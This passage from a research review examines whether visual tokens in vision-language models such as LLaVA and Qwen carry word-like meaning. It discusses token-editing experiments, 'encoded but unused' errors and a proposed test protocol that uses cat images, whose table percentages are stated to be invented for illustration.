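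With DINOv2, VISTA averaged 1.43 points for removal and 1.46 for replacement. Kravets and colleagues report these as improvements of 35% and 47% over the best existing results, which were 1.06 for removal (VisionSAE) and 0.99 for replacement (PatchSAE). But the existing methods used CLIP, and VISTA scored below both of them when it also used CLIP, so the improvement depends heavily on the change of encoder.

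Replacement is a more convincing test than removal. Almost any damage to a cat's tokens could stop the model from saying "cat", but random damage is unlikely to make it say "dog". Removal also left a gap that the model filled. With a cat removed from a couch, the model described a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf.

The edits rarely worked without the autoencoder loss. Kravets and colleagues take this as evidence that the loss aligns visual tokens with text features, but vector length could also explain it. The loss favours shorter token vectors, and the same edit changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so the edits may have been too weak for the model trained without the loss. Scaling each edit to the length of its token vector would settle which explanation is right.

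VISTA trains its projector to make visual tokens fit text features. Its results show that a model can use such features at image positions, but not that an ordinary model's visual tokens already contain them.

#### Swapping words in an ordinary model

The small informal test of the Jacobian lens on LLaVA-1.5-7B included edits to a model without such training. Each edit took two words, such as "dog" and "cat", and swapped the amounts of their lens directions in the vectors. At a strength of 1, which is an exact swap, the model was undecided between the two words. Its answer flipped completely at about 1.25 to 1.5. Swapping two words unrelated to the picture had no effect at the same strength.

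After the swap, the model described a Dalmatian on a field as a cat with black and white spots standing on grass. The spots remained, so the tokens seem to have carried the animal's appearance separately from the direction for "dog". After another edit changed "car" to "plane", the model described a picture of a parking lot as a plane in the sky with a white car in front of it.

These are a few examples from a test with 39 images and 13 categories. The edits covered both the prompt's text and the visual tokens, so they don't show that changing the visual tokens caused the results. Kravets and colleagues edited the two kinds of token separately for one picture of a cat on a couch. The model described a dog on the couch when they edited only the visual tokens, and a dog playing in the grass with a cat beside it when they edited the text tokens instead.

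### Does the model use what its tokens contain?

#### Evidence for the right answer behind a wrong one

In October 2026, Veikherman and colleagues asked how often a model answers wrongly even though its visual tokens contain the right answer. They used about 6,000 photographs with questions about the colour, material or shape of an object. The model chose each answer from a fixed list, such as 11 colours.

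One classifier used the rank score at the tokens inside the object's box to test whether evidence for the correct answer was present. A separate classifier checked for evidence of the object itself. An error counted as "encoded but unused" only if both classifiers found evidence, which they did for 84.4% of errors in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Since the classifiers make mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the classifiers then failed to find evidence. If $q$ is the share of errors with no detected evidence in the original images, and $q_{\text{noise}}$ is the share after adding noise, the bound is

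$$1 - \frac{q}{q_{\text{noise}}}$$

For LLaVA, $q$ is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies that $q_{\text{noise}}$ is about 69%. The bound assumes that when evidence is truly missing, the classifiers fail to find it at least as often as they do in the noisy images. Errors with missing evidence can then make up at most 15.6/69, or about 22.5%, of all errors. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

That assumption could fail because objects have typical colours. A token for a banana might rank "yellow" highly even if it contained nothing about the colour of that particular banana. The classifiers' results would then suggest colour information that the token doesn't have. The bound doesn't correct for this, because noise hides the banana as well as its colour. Repeating the analysis on objects with unusual colours would help test for this problem.

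Information can also go unused because it takes a usable form too late. In Qwen, the evidence for colours and objects rises sharply near the end of the network, where few layers remain for text tokens to attend to it. The information must come from earlier visual tokens, where it may be in a form that is harder to use.

Veikherman and colleagues tested their diagnosis by multiplying the text's attention weights on the object's tokens by about 7.4 before renormalizing. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others, but made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates supports the diagnosis, though about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. Some corrections may also be luck, since a changed answer has a fair chance of being right when there are only five possible shapes. Boosting attention to another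 region of the same size would show how many corrections happen by chance.

The form of the question can also matter. In the informal test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model said yes to all 39 questions about whether an absent object, such as a lamp, was in the picture. When the question offered a choice between the absent object and one that was there, the model's answer exactly matched the correct one in 75 of 78 trials. The constant "yes" may be partly due to the prompt, which placed the question before the image. The same model answers about 86% of similar questions in the POPE benchmark correctly.

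#### Several facts in one patch

A lens can return "bus", "yellow" and "two" for the same token, but the model may not be able to use all three. Fan and colleagues tested this with 70 images in which the object or text fit inside a single patch. Thirty showed objects, 20 text on a white background, and 20 text on a coloured background. For each image, they asked the model what was shown, what colour it was and how many there were.

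The model recognized six objects, and for five of those it also got the colour and number right. This suggests that one patch can supply several facts, but with only six objects, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 36% to over 99%. The model also failed to recognize most of the objects, so the result applies to the few patches it could read best.

It read short strings such as "Fu" and even "Jack", but did much worse on strings like "gb" that its tokenizer splits into several pieces. When asked about colour, it often gave the colour of the background, as in the earlier example of the green digit.

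CLIP mixes information across patches before the language model receives them, so information about an object that fits in one patch can end up in several visual tokens. A stricter version of the test would keep the object's token and replace all the others with tokens from a blank image. If the model still answered all three questions, the facts must have come from that token.

### A protocol for LLaVA-1.5 and cats

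The following protocol applies these checks to one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one class, "cat". The sample sizes are illustrative.

1. **Images.** Collect 200 photographs with one cat and 200 without, half of them showing a dog. Use half of each set to choose layers and settings, and the rest only for the final results. Place the image before the question.
2. **Tokens.** Sort the visual tokens into sink, dead and alive tokens by their similarity across images. Analyse the alive tokens whose patches lie mostly on the cat, and report how many cat patches this excludes.
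3. **Readings.** Apply the embedding lens at the input, the logit lens at one fixed layer, and LatentLens at the input and a middle layer. Build the LatentLens collection with LLaVA's own language model. Give all three lenses the same candidate words and count how often "cat" is in the top five.
4. **Chance.** Lay each cat's outline over a picture without a cat and count again. Report the pictures of dogs separately, because a token that only represents "small furry animal" may pass there too.
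5. **Location.** Compare alive tokens on the cat with alive tokens elsewhere in the same picture.
6. **Removal.** Replace the cat's tokens with the average visual token and ask which animal is in the picture. As a control, replace the same number of alive tokens elsewhere.
7. **Substitution.** Replace the cat's tokens with a vector for "cat", scaled to their original length. Try both the input embedding and a vector for "cat" in context. Use "dog" and random vectors as controls. Ask what the animal is, what sound it makes and what colour it is.

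The next table shows what the results would imply for the four meanings of "a visual token is in the vocabulary space." Its percentages are invented for illustration. In the first three rows, each pair gives the rate on cats, then the chance rate from step 4.

| Meaning | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| The token lies near the word's input embedding | Embedding lens finds "cat" at the input: 40% against 2% | 3% against 2% |
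| The token decodes to the word | Logit lens finds "cat": 35% against 4%, and mostly on the cat | 6% against 5%, or as often elsewhere in the picture |
| The token resembles the word in context | LatentLens finds "cat": 60% against 8%, including after subtracting each layer's average | 60% against 50%, or no difference after the subtraction |
| The model uses the token as it would use the word | After substitution with "cat", answers about the animal, its sound and its colour stay as accurate as before, while "dog" changes the first two | "Cat" works no better than a random vector |

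With 100 test images containing cats, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so detecting small differences between lenses would require more images.

The fourth row is likely to give a mixed result. Substituting "cat" might preserve the answers about the animal and its sound but not its colour, since the word doesn't specify whether this cat is black or ginger. The visual token would then function like the word "cat" but also carry additional information, as the Dalmatian's spots suggest.

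If removing the cat's tokens makes the model stop naming the cat but substitution doesn't restore the answer, the model uses information from those tokens in a form that neither vector for "cat" reproduces. If removal has little effect, neighbouring tokens may also hold the information. Repeating the removal with a border of one or two patches around the cat would test this. In a model like Chameleon, the removal should also cover the end-of-image token.
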